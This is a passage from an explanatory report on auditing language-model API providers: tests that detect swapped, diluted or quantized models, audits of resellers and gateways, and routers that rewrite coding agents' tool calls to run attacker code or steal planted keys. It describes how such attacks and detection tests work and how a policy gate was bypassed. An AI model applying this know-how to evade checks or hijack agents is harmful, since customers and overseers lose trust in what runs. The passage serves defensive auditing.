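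The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that the researchers could reach returned. It also normally compares a service with its own past, so it misses a provider that has served the wrong model from the first day. A new graphics processor or software library can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a cheap alarm that prompts a more thorough test.

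### Log probabilities from the tester's own copy

A tester with the claimed model's weights can calculate log probabilities without relying on the provider. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the provider's answers and a trusted copy of the model. The tester runs each answer through the copy to get the probability of every token in the answer.

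The test measures how surprising each answer is. A token's surprisal is its log probability with the sign reversed. In the earlier example, "Canberra" had a probability of 0.90 and a surprisal of 0.11, while "Sydney" had a probability of 0.06 and a surprisal of 2.81. If a third token had the remaining 4%, the claimed model's average surprisal at that position would be 0.39. "Sydney" is then about 2.4 more surprising than average and "Canberra" about 0.3 less. Adding up these differences over a whole answer gives its excess surprisal S. Dividing by the amount that S typically varies gives a standardized score:

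z = S / √V

Here V is the sum of the variances at each position. Most answers from the claimed model should have a z close to zero. An answer from another model tends to include tokens that are improbable under the claimed model, which makes z large.

Honest providers can also produce surprising answers, because they choose their own temperature, discourage repetition or add a standard instruction to every prompt. These choices shift all the answers together, whereas dilution makes a few stand out. The tester therefore first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores sum as close to zero as possible, then counts the answers with a z above 3.

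To set the threshold, the tester generates honest answers under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and uses the configuration with the most high scores. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a provider fails if more than 5 of 200 answers score above 3. At ε = 0.1, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so roughly a quarter of those have to score above 3 for the provider to fail.

The table shows how often the test caught 10% dilution of Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests. The short answers had at most 30 tokens and the long ones at most 400.

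| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (related model that is cheaper to run) | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The test has the most trouble detecting the previous release of the same model. Doubling the number of requests helped in three of the four cases, in one of them raising power from 69% to 93%. But for long answers from the developer's own service, power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% dilution. The same release was much easier to detect when another company served it, so results for a substitute may depend on who hosts it.

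A previous release is a plausible substitute. A provider may already have it installed, and customers are less likely to notice the change. But a previous release with the same number of parameters, such as Qwen3.6-27B, saves little. The smaller sibling would save more, and the test caught it most of the time.

On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They couldn't inspect those machines, so they judged honesty by what the providers published and whether the service obeyed the temperature setting. The test's threshold has to allow for a realistic range of settings. When the researchers left out the configurations that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. The test also flagged one provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones because that provider adds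 its own instructions to every prompt, even though it says so in its documentation.

On short answers, the test almost never flagged the endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights. On long answers, it still passed the 4-bit Qwen endpoints but flagged the 4-bit Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits.

Mei and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Model Equality Testing, which never caught 10% dilution in their main comparison. This is consistent with the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, which was for providers that altered every answer. Dilution makes a much smaller difference, and allowing for many honest configurations raises the threshold for detecting it.

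An audit with API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in provider charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The research firm could easily afford this for its 70-billion-parameter model, though it would need larger hardware than for a 27-billion-parameter one. Only the developer could run the test on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because the test requires the model's weights.

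### Prompts on which a model is nearly undecided

A test that uses only a model's text output can have some of the sensitivity of one that uses log probabilities. The B3IT test, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), does this by finding "border inputs", prompts where a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens.

A model gives each token a raw score and then turns the scores into probabilities. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by d, the leading one has the probability

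p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. With an exact tie, p is 50%. Suppose an update to the model raises one of the scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 50.25%, and nobody could notice this without tens of thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, p becomes 99.995%, so the model switches from alternating between two answers to always giving the same one. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, tied tokens make a small change easier and easier to detect, while a prompt with one clear winner becomes useless.

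Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round numbers, and a server's changing workload adds further noise. The tester can find border inputs by trial and error:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Sample five of these prompts 50 times each, to record how often the model gives each answer.
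3. Later, sample each of the five prompts three more times and compare the answers with the record.

The test takes only three samples per prompt, so it averages over five prompts. A prompt with a 50:50 split gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, even if nothing has changed. If the prompts are independent, all five will do this only about 0.1% of the time.

On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests that cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% to 78% had at least one usable prompt, depending on how long the researchers searched and whether they also paid for reasoning tokens. They couldn't test two endpoints because the model reasoned before answering and Amazon hid the reasoning, including the first token.

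A tester has to search for new border inputs for each model, because one model's border input is no more likely than any other prompt to work for another model. Like Log Probability Tracking, B3IT compares a service with its own past behavior, so it can't detect a provider that has always served the wrong model.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an announcement in Together AI's public changelog that the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

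### Recognizing a known model

A fingerprint is a statistical pattern in a model's answers that helps distinguish it from other models. With a library of fingerprints, a tester can test which model a service is running, as well as whether the model has changed.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sends a model up to eight chosen prompts and passes the answers to a trained classifier. Some prompts ask about the model itself, such as the size of its training set. The answers are often made up, but they tend to differ between models. LLMmap identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even when the application added unknown instructions or retrieved documents. A second version compares the answers with stored fingerprints, so the tester can add new models without retraining. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) reports 93.89% accuracy with three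 prompts chosen by an automated search.

LLMmap is designed to ignore small differences in how a company uses a model, so it isn't good at detecting quantization. It also assumes that one model gave all the answers. Modified models are harder for it to identify. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the right parent model first in only 5 of 22 cases.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a classifier that read only ordinary answers and used a fixed threshold missed substitutes that took over mid-conversation. This matters for agents because they send the history of a task with every request. If a router switched models at step 8 of the research firm's task, the new model would continue from seven steps of the old model's text.

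### IRIS: fingerprints from random strings

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents IRIS, a fingerprinting method that can also handle dilution. The tester asks a model for something random, such as a digit, a number from a fixed range, 16 coin flips or a string of eight digits. Language models are bad at this, and their biases differ from model to model. The researchers asked a local copy of Qwen3-8B for a random digit 120 times and got the same digit every time. With its reasoning set to minimal, gpt-oss-120b began 41% of its digit strings with 274.

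The tester begins by collecting labeled answers from a reference endpoint for the claimed model and from models that a dishonest provider might use instead. Software turns each answer into 179 numbers, including how often each symbol occurs, which symbols follow each other and how long the repeated runs are. A classifier learns from these to estimate the probability that an answer came from each model in the library. The score of an answer y is

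s(y) = −log P(claimed model | y)

An answer that the classifier attributes to the claimed model with 50% probability scores 0.69, and one with 1% probability scores 4.61.

IRIS tests for complete substitution by averaging the scores of all the answers and raising an alarm if the average is higher than an honest provider would normally produce. It also names the model that best explains all the answers. The number of answers needed depends on how similar the two models are. To estimate it, the tester first measures the error rate with one to four answers, then extrapolates, since the error falls roughly exponentially as answers are added.

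Averages work less well for dilution, because honest answers outnumber the others. IRIS instead counts "tells", which are answers with a score above a threshold. Let α₁ be the share of honest answers that are tells, q the share of the substitute's answers that are, and f the share observed in the test. Under the mixture formula, the expected value of f is (1 − ε)α₁ + εq. Solving for ε gives the estimate

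ε = (f − α₁) / (q − α₁)

Suppose α₁ is 5%, q is 42%, and 62 of 500 answers are tells, so f is 12.4%. The estimated dilution is then 0.074/0.37, or 20%. If the substitute isn't in the library, its q is unknown but can't exceed 1. Setting q to 1 gives a lower bound of 0.074/0.95, or about 8%.

IRIS identifies a diluting model using all the probabilities from the classifier. Each model in the library has a typical set of average probabilities, and IRIS finds the mixture of these sets that comes closest to the averages in the test. If no model in the library fits well enough, IRIS reports the substitute as unknown.

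### How well IRIS works

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 17 models through OpenRouter and mixed them to imitate a dishonest router. There are 272 ways to choose a claimed model and a substitute from 17 models. They set aside 54 of these because the substitute produced too few tells. For the other 218, they used 80 answers per test:

| Dilution ε | Tests that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
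| 0 (honest) | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

Estimates of ε were typically off by about 0.04 when the substitute was in the library. When it wasn't, IRIS still caught 78% of cases at 30% dilution, because detection mostly depends on knowing the claimed model well.

The 54 excluded pairs are disproportionately important because many were closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3, or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. A cautious cheater might choose a cheaper model from the same family. Some pairs also had false-alarm rates well above the average, including one at 56%. A stricter statistical test reduced that rate to 39%, but it also lowered detection at 30% dilution from 85% to 78%.

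IRIS is fairly good at ignoring harmless changes. Slightly changing a model's temperature raised an alarm in 8% of tests, compared with 78% for replacing the model completely. Setting the temperature to zero raised an alarm in 60% of tests because the model then repeated itself.

The test is also weaker if a router sends requests to the substitute in long runs, as Anthropic's "sticky" routing did by accident in 2025, because 80 answers then contain less independent evidence than 80 separately routed ones. In a simulation with 30% dilution and runs averaging 16 requests, detection fell from 100% to 77%, and the 95% confidence interval for ε contained the true value only 35% of the time. The tester can reduce this problem by spreading the requests over more sessions.

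The researchers also compared real providers. They chose three open-weight models, told OpenRouter which provider to use, and collected 1,906 answers. In 14 of the 15 pairs of providers they tested, the two providers gave different distributions of answers. DeepInfra's 4-bit version of a DeepSeek model was easy to tell from an 8-bit one (AUC 0.97). Two providers that both advertised 8-bit versions of Mistral Nemo differed even more clearly (AUC 1.00). The only pair IRIS couldn't separate was two 16-bit versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

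The differences in these 14 pairs could have arisen without cheating. Labels disclosed some of them, such as 4-bit against 8-bit, and different serving software could explain the rest. The comparison also had no trusted reference, so it can't show which provider in a pair was closer to the original. The research firm therefore needs a reference endpoint whose precision and settings match the contract. If it compared its provider with another reseller, it would probably find a difference whether or not anyone was cheating.

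### How many requests a test needs

The simplest way to detect dilution is to raise an alarm as soon as one tell appears. A request reaches the substitute with probability ε, and the substitute's answer is a tell with probability q, so each request exposes the substitution with probability εq. If the requests are independent, the chance that m of them all fail to expose it is

(1 − εq)^m ≤ e^(−εqm)

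The tester wants this to be no more than δ, the tolerated chance of missing the substitution. Setting e^(−εqm) = δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≈ ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Zhang and colleagues measured q = 0.42 when a 4-bit version of the tiny Qwen3-0.6B replaced the 16-bit version and the prompt asked for 16 random bits. At that q, a tester needs ln(20)/(0.1 × 0.42), or about 72 requests, for a 95% chance of detecting 10% dilution. Detecting 1% dilution with the same probability takes about 714 requests.

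The choice of prompt matters a lot. When the researchers asked the same two versions for a single number from a fixed range, q was only 0.06, no higher than for honest answers. Model size may matter too. With features that ignored the length and format of the answers, q was 0.35 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.74 at 1.7 billion and 1.00 at 4 billion. About 30 requests would be enough for the largest of these. Three small models from one family are too few to show that the trend continues to 70 billion parameters.

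The formula leaves out false alarms. At the threshold in the 4-bit example, about 5% of honest answers also counted as tells. Over 72 requests, an honest provider would produce at least one tell with probability 1 − 0.95⁷², or 97.5%, so a tester who complained at the first tell would wrongly accuse almost every honest provider.

One remedy is a stricter threshold, under which no more than about one honest answer in 1,440 is a tell. That keeps the false-positive rate at 5% over 72 requests. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 4,300 answers from the reference endpoint with no tells. A stricter threshold also reduces q, so the tester needs more than 72 requests.

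The other remedy is to keep the threshold and count the tells. Their share rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 42% = 8.7% at 10% dilution, but only to 5.37% at 1% dilution. The table gives the approximate number of requests needed for a 95% chance of detection.

| Dilution ε | Alarm at the first tell, if honest answers had none | Counting tells, with 5% honest tells and a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
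| 10% | 72 | 500 |
| 1% | 714 | 39,000 |

When the tester has to count, a tenfold reduction in dilution requires almost a hundred times as many requests. The same inverse-square rule made small losses in accuracy hard to detect.

At DeepSeek V4 Pro's peak prices, 39,000 requests with 100 input tokens and 30 output tokens each would cost only about $10. But the tester also has to know the honest rate very precisely, because if a harmless software update raised it from 5% to 5.4%, an honest provider would look as though it were diluting 1% of requests. A provider might also notice 39,000 requests for random strings and treat them differently.

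Even a planned number of requests can be too low. Zhang and colleagues sized one set of tests to catch 30% dilution 90% of the time, but the tests caught it 73% of the time on average, and about 18% of the pairs reached the target. They had calibrated each pair with about 33 answers, so their estimates of α₁ and q were rough.

### Choosing a test

The research firm could run B3IT every hour at little cost to detect changes, then test the model with API-TAIL or IRIS if B3IT raises an alarm. The firm should also run one of those two tests at the start, in case the provider has never served the claimed model.

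| Test | What the tester needs | Requests to the provider per test | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text; a reference endpoint | About 250 | Complete swaps between model families; 4-bit weights | Dilution; 8-bit weights when only text is available |
| Log Probability Tracking | Log probabilities from the provider | 10 in each of two periods | Very small changes over time | A model that was wrong from the start |
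| API-TAIL | Text; the claimed model's weights and a graphics processor | 200 | 10% dilution with another family or a smaller sibling | The previous release; some 4-bit versions |
| B3IT | Text; control of the temperature | 15, after a search for suitable prompts | Small changes over time | A model that was wrong from the start; services that hide their reasoning |
| LLMmap | Text; a trained classifier | Up to 8 | Which known model is running | Quantization; dilution |
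| IRIS | Text; labeled answers from the claimed model and likely substitutes | 80 in the main experiment | Dilution of 30% or more, with an estimate of ε and often the substitute's name | Close relatives; dilution of 10% or less |

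## What audits of real providers and routers have found

Researchers have run several of these tests on paid services, starting with companies that host open-weight models. In 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints failed Model Equality Testing, and IRIS later distinguished the two providers in 14 of 15 pairs. Later studies examined unofficial resellers, commercial gateways and free routers, and some also checked for overcharging and theft.

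### Unofficial resellers of closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access to their models in some countries, including China, so resellers offer it there instead. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call a reseller's service a "shadow API" if it sells closed models in restricted regions, uses its own access keys and doesn't document where its answers come from. This definition excludes Microsoft's Azure and routers such as OpenRouter that disclose their suppliers.

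To find these resellers, the researchers looked at the code behind papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called language models over the internet, 21 used at least one shadow API. Searching GitHub for the web addresses of these APIs eventually led to 17 resellers and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since shut down.

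The researchers audited three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They tested eight models at each, which makes 24 endpoints, and used LLMmap to identify the model behind each one. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the answers matched a model other than the advertised one:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
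| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek release | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

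The last four results don't look like ordinary cost-cutting, because LLMmap matched each endpoint to a newer or larger model than the one advertised. Reseller A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could probably have served the newer model at a profit. LLMmap may also have confused closely related models.

The evidence is mixed for what looks like the most blatant fraud in the table, the apparent substitution of GLM-4-9B for GPT-5. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult contest math problems, the two endpoints scored only 2.2 to 7.8 points below the real GPT-5, which solves most of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a model roughly the size of GLM-4-9B, solved 3.3% of them when the researchers ran it, so a 9-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have written the endpoints' answers. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the reseller sent different questions to different models.

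The evidence that reseller H substituted another model for GPT-4o mini is stronger. H's answers matched Qwen2.5-7B's, failed Model Equality Testing on both mathematics and science questions, and were much worse on mathematics than the real GPT-4o mini's. H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini. A customer who tested only science questions might not have noticed the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9% on GPQA and GPT-4o mini 44.6%.

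LLMmap made few mistakes when the researchers tested it on six of their own endpoints, three honest and three dishonest. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so it is very unlikely that all 11 mismatches are errors. The real false-alarm rate could be higher, though, because a reseller may add its own instructions to every prompt, and *AgentProv* (2026) warns that such instructions can make text-based tests flag honest providers.

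Zhang, Jiang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, that a different model is running. They call it a "deceptive model claim" when a seller advertises one model and the fingerprint matches another, but say this doesn't establish the seller's intent.

### The right fingerprint and the wrong answers

The largest drop in quality in this audit was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though all three resellers' endpoints passed the LLMmap fingerprint test for that model. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's own endpoint answered 83.82% correctly, while the resellers' endpoints averaged 36.95%. On a set of legal questions, the resellers scored 40 to 43 points below Google.

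The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model but turned off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. This may partly explain the low scores, but models that don't reason before answering have scored far above 37% on MedQA since 2023. The researchers also mention wrong settings, shortened prompts and hidden changes to the prompt, any of which could lower scores more. The three resellers' scores were within a point of one another, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier.

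These resellers also distorted safety tests, making Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look safer than it was. Under one method of tricking models into answering harmful requests, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness, compared with about 0.67 through the resellers.

Here too, the reseller's markup didn't predict the loss of accuracy in a regression over the 24 endpoints (p = 0.49), although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

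### Ten commercial gateways

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten gateways with a tool called GateScope. The tool sends 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, with instructions to list the reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. It then records features such as whether the answer is right and the number and length of the steps. For each of 24 models, a classifier learns from the official service's answers to recognize that model. A gateway's score is the share of its answers that the classifier attributes to the claimed model.

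Nine of the ten gateways sold GPT-5, and their results ranged from 13% to 97%. Four were above 90% and three were below 50%. The table compares four gateways, which the researchers kept anonymous:

| Service | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | 97% | 98% | 90% | 89% |
| Gateway 1 | 97% | 93% | 88% | 89% |
| Gateway 2 | 48% | 62% | 83% | 83% |
| Gateway 3 | 35% | 86% | 39% | 82% |
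| Gateway 4 | 13% | 47% | not sold | 52% |

If substitution were the only cause, and the classifier never mistook the substitute for GPT-5, the mixture formula would put ε at about 64% for Gateway 3 and 87% for Gateway 4. The estimate for Gateway 3 is more plausible, because it scored at least 78% on every model it sold except GPT-5 and o3, so the problem was specific to those two. Gateway 4 did badly on every model, including GPT-4.1 nano, which is so cheap that replacing it would save almost nothing. A fault affecting all of its answers, such as an instruction added to every prompt, would explain this better than substitution.

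GateScope also includes a memory test. The tester tells the model that it is a toy expert whose favorite toy is LEGO, later changes the favorite to Transformers, and fills the rest of a 25-turn conversation with other topics. The tester checks three times whether the model remembers. Over five runs, the official GPT-5 passed 14 of 15 checks and Gateway 2's version passed 4. The gateway may have used a weaker model or silently deleted part of the conversation. Either would be serious for an agent, which depends on the history of its task at every step. Gateways don't always do worse than the official service, though. One gateway's GPT-4o mini passed 13 checks, while OpenAI's passed 8.

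The researchers also compared what each gateway charged for GPT-4o with its published prices. Eight of the ten bills matched exactly, and the other two were 7.6% and 62.8% too high.

Billing errors like these are weaker evidence of cheating than they seem. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of how to choose between models, found that one gateway bill was 37% higher than the gateway's listed prices implied and 21% lower than another price list implied. Repeating a set of requests changed the total by 3.8%. Introductory discounts and outdated price lists can cause such differences, so a customer should ask for an explanation before alleging fraud.

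Lin and colleagues found no disclosure of these practices in the gateways' public documents. They tested each gateway from one location during one period, and they say outside measurements can't determine the cause. Because the results don't name the gateways, customers can't use them to avoid the bad ones.

### Companies that host Kimi K2

More than a dozen companies host Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. After users complained that the model handled tool calls badly at some hosts, Moonshot released a test, described in *K2 Vendor Verifier*, that sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service.

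The first score measures whether the host's model calls a tool at the right moments. Let P be the share of the host's tool calls that came on requests where the official model also called a tool, and R the share of the official model's tool calls that the host's model matched. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With precision of 82.0% and recall of 85.2%, F1 is 83.6%. Even the official service scores below 100% because the model's decisions vary from run to run. For the September 2025 version of K2, Moonshot's own service averaged 84% when tested against its earlier answers, so Moonshot accepts any host that scores above 80%. The second score is the share of tool calls that have a valid format.

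These are the results for that version on November 15, 2025:

| Service | Tool-call decisions (F1) | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 84% on average | 100% |
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, NovitaAI | At least 80% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | At least 80% | 99.8% |
| Chutes | At least 80% | 96.7% |
| Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud, Together | At least 80% | 72.0% to 72.9% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
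| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| vLLM, standard installation | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang, standard installation | At least 80% | 73.1% |

vLLM and SGLang, in the last two rows, are free programs for running models. Moonshot's inclusion of them makes the results much easier to interpret. Four hosts had a valid format about 72% of the time, almost the same as SGLang in its standard form. They had probably installed ordinary software without adding anything to enforce the format. There is no need to suppose that they used a different model.

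vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much damage software alone can do. Its author ran the genuine K2 weights on vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's service produced 1,286. There were three causes:

1. vLLM left out a marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a more complex data structure, and fragments of code ended up in the prompt.
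3. vLLM discarded tool calls if their labels differed slightly from the expected pattern.

After Moonshot corrected its template, the author reran the test and got about 1,000 valid calls. The F1 score was 83.6%, nearly the same as Moonshot's agreement with itself. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents these calls by limiting which tokens the model can choose, but vLLM couldn't yet do this.

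A router can cause a similar failure. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), a gateway silently dropped the descriptions of all 24 tools because nobody had declared that the model supported tool calls. The setup failed all six tests, and from the outside it was indistinguishable from a bad model.

Wrong settings were another common cause. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6 in 2026, attributes "a significant portion" of the strange benchmark scores users reported to misused sampling settings, but gives no percentage. Moonshot's service now enforces the correct temperature. The company also found widespread differences between hosts and expanded its test to six parts. In one part, the model writes long solutions to mathematics problems, which can reveal quantization damage that short answers hide. The whole test takes about 15 hours on two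 servers with eight graphics processors each.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so it benefits if they look bad. It has reduced this conflict of interest by publishing its method and half of the requests. EvalScope, a separate testing program, includes those requests and Moonshot's reference answers in its *k2 verifier*, so customers can repeat the comparison.

An honest mistake of this kind can hurt a customer more than a deliberate substitution. If 72% of the research firm's tool calls had a valid format, its 20-step tasks would finish only about 64% of the time with up to three tries per call, and almost never without retries.

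### Routers that change commands or steal keys

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) investigated whether routers attack their customers, whereas the studies discussed so far tested whether customers got the right model. The team bought access to 28 paid routers from Chinese online marketplaces and independent web shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

Crosley (2026) describes the method in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router inside a sealed environment, executed every tool call that came back and watched for suspicious network connections or file changes. They counted a router as malicious only if it replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled. They also included their own access keys for cloud computing and cryptocurrency in the agent's traffic and monitored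 those keys.

| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool calls to run malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted key for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency account | 0 | 1 |

Nine of 428 routers (about 2%) altered tool calls. The true number may be higher, because two of the nine attacked only under certain conditions, and other routers may attack only under conditions that the tests didn't meet.

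The sample of paid routers is too small to show that paying makes a router safer. One in 28 is 3.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of key theft among paid routers could also be due to chance. If they stole keys as often as the free ones, a sample of 28 would still show no key theft about 30% of the time.

A router can also put its customers at risk unintentionally. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's routers began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 access credentials from 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, a customer normally configures only the first router and can't see any that follow.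 The owners of the 440 sessions therefore had no way to know that their work was passing through a decoy.

Fu and colleagues recount that attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a well-known software router, in March 2026 to steal credentials. A company that ran its own router to avoid untrustworthy resellers could still have installed one of these versions.

### Three defenses for the customer

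Liu and colleagues tested three defenses that a customer can install without help from the router or the model's developer.

The first is a policy gate, which blocks a command if it downloads from a website or installs a software package that isn't on an approved list. It stopped all 1,000 altered commands in the test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. The second is anomaly screening, which scores how suspicious each tool call looks. It flagged 89.0% of the straightforward attacks and 50.0% of those that swapped in a malicious software package, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the screening caught 43.5% of the straightforward attacks and almost none of the others. The third is a log of every request and response, which helps the customer work out afterward which sessions a bad router handled but doesn't block attacks.

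The gate got its perfect score on commands that the researchers generated themselves without trying to evade it. An attacker who knew about the gate and hid the malicious code at a location on the approved list got past it every time. The approved lists that Fu and colleagues tested also only partly reduced the risk.

A policy gate is still worth having because it adds little overhead and stops crude attacks. But none of these defenses can show the customer what the model originally wrote or protect a key that the router has already read.

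### Which sellers look worst

| Type of seller | What the audits found | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Official services | Little evidence of secret substitution; accidental faults such as Anthropic's bugs in 2025 | Most audits use these services as the reference, so they can't expose a fault in them |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Frequent differences, many of them due to software, settings or disclosed quantization | How many of the remaining differences are deliberate |
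| Documented routers | Results that depend heavily on which host answers | How often the routers themselves alter anything |
| Commercial gateways | Some close to the original, others far from it | Who they are, and whether they switched models |
| Unofficial resellers and free routers | Fingerprints of other models, large losses of accuracy, altered commands and stolen keys | How common this is outside the services tested |

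The evidence of deception is strongest for sellers who hide their identity and suppliers. That fits their incentives, because they have little reputation to lose and can reopen under another name. For companies that host open-weight models, incompetence explains more of the evidence than fraud.

These studies can't be combined into one figure for the whole market because they count different things. The 46% from *Real Money, Fake Models* is a share of endpoints at three resellers, the 2% from *Your Agent Is Mine* is a share of routers, and GateScope reports shares of answers. *Your Agent Is Mine* would count a router as harmless if it passed every answer along unchanged, even if it always served the wrong model.

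None of the samples is random. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose popular resellers that academics used, and most of the routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* came from Chinese-language markets and communities. The 24 reseller endpoints are also not independent, since they belong to three sellers, who may share suppliers. Estimating a rate for the whole market would require a random sample weighted by how many requests each service handles, and nobody has published one. The figures also go out of date quickly, because a host can fix its software in an afternoon and a reseller can change suppliers without telling anyone.

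### A sub-agent with an unknown supplier

If the bicycle maker doesn't know where its research firm rents its model, it can't take any of these percentages as its own risk, but it can learn more by asking what type of seller the firm uses. A firm that buys from the model's developer, or from a named host through a router set to use only that host, should be able to say so in one sentence. If the firm refuses to answer, or can name only a cheap reseller, the bicycle maker should assume that the worst findings might apply.

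Quality varies from model to model within one company, so a host's good reputation isn't enough. In tests on the same day, DeepInfra's tool calls were all correctly formatted for one version of Kimi K2, but only 87% were valid for another. Reseller E's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed both the fingerprint test and Model Equality Testing, while its GPT-5 failed both. The research firm therefore has to test the exact model it uses, through the same route as its sub-agent, and include tool calls.

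The bicycle maker should also leave passwords and payment keys out of any task it delegates. Tests can help it find a better supplier next month, but a router that has already copied a key will still have it.

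## Where tests from outside fail

An outside test works only if the tester controls the text that reaches the model and sees exactly what comes back. The provider also has to treat the test like any other request. A caller in a delegation chain often lacks that control, and a dishonest provider has good reason to treat tests differently.

### Testing through a sub-agent

Suppose the bicycle maker's planning agent uses a prompt from IRIS to ask the research firm's sub-agent for eight random digits. The sub-agent's software adds its own instructions and list of tools to the request. The model may decline because the request has nothing to do with batteries, or it may run a short program to produce the digits, which then don't reflect the model's own biases. Comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model wouldn't work either, because the bicycle maker doesn't know the sub-agent's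 instructions and so can't give them to the copy.

The research firm can send its own prompts but may still get too little text back for a test. *AgentProv*, a paper published in August 2026 by the German research center CISPA, reports that when a model calls a tool, some services return only the structured call and drop the surrounding text. Instructions that the provider adds to the prompt can also make a text-based test flag the right model as a substitute.

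The CISPA researchers measured how often this happens with five small open-weight models. They changed only the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's request, and left the weights and sampling settings alone. They then compared each altered service with the original using four tests, including the rank-based uniformity test (RUT) from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how many of the five unchanged models each test flagged.

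| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | RUT | LLMmap, adapted | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One sentence telling the model to be helpful | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer-service instructions of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

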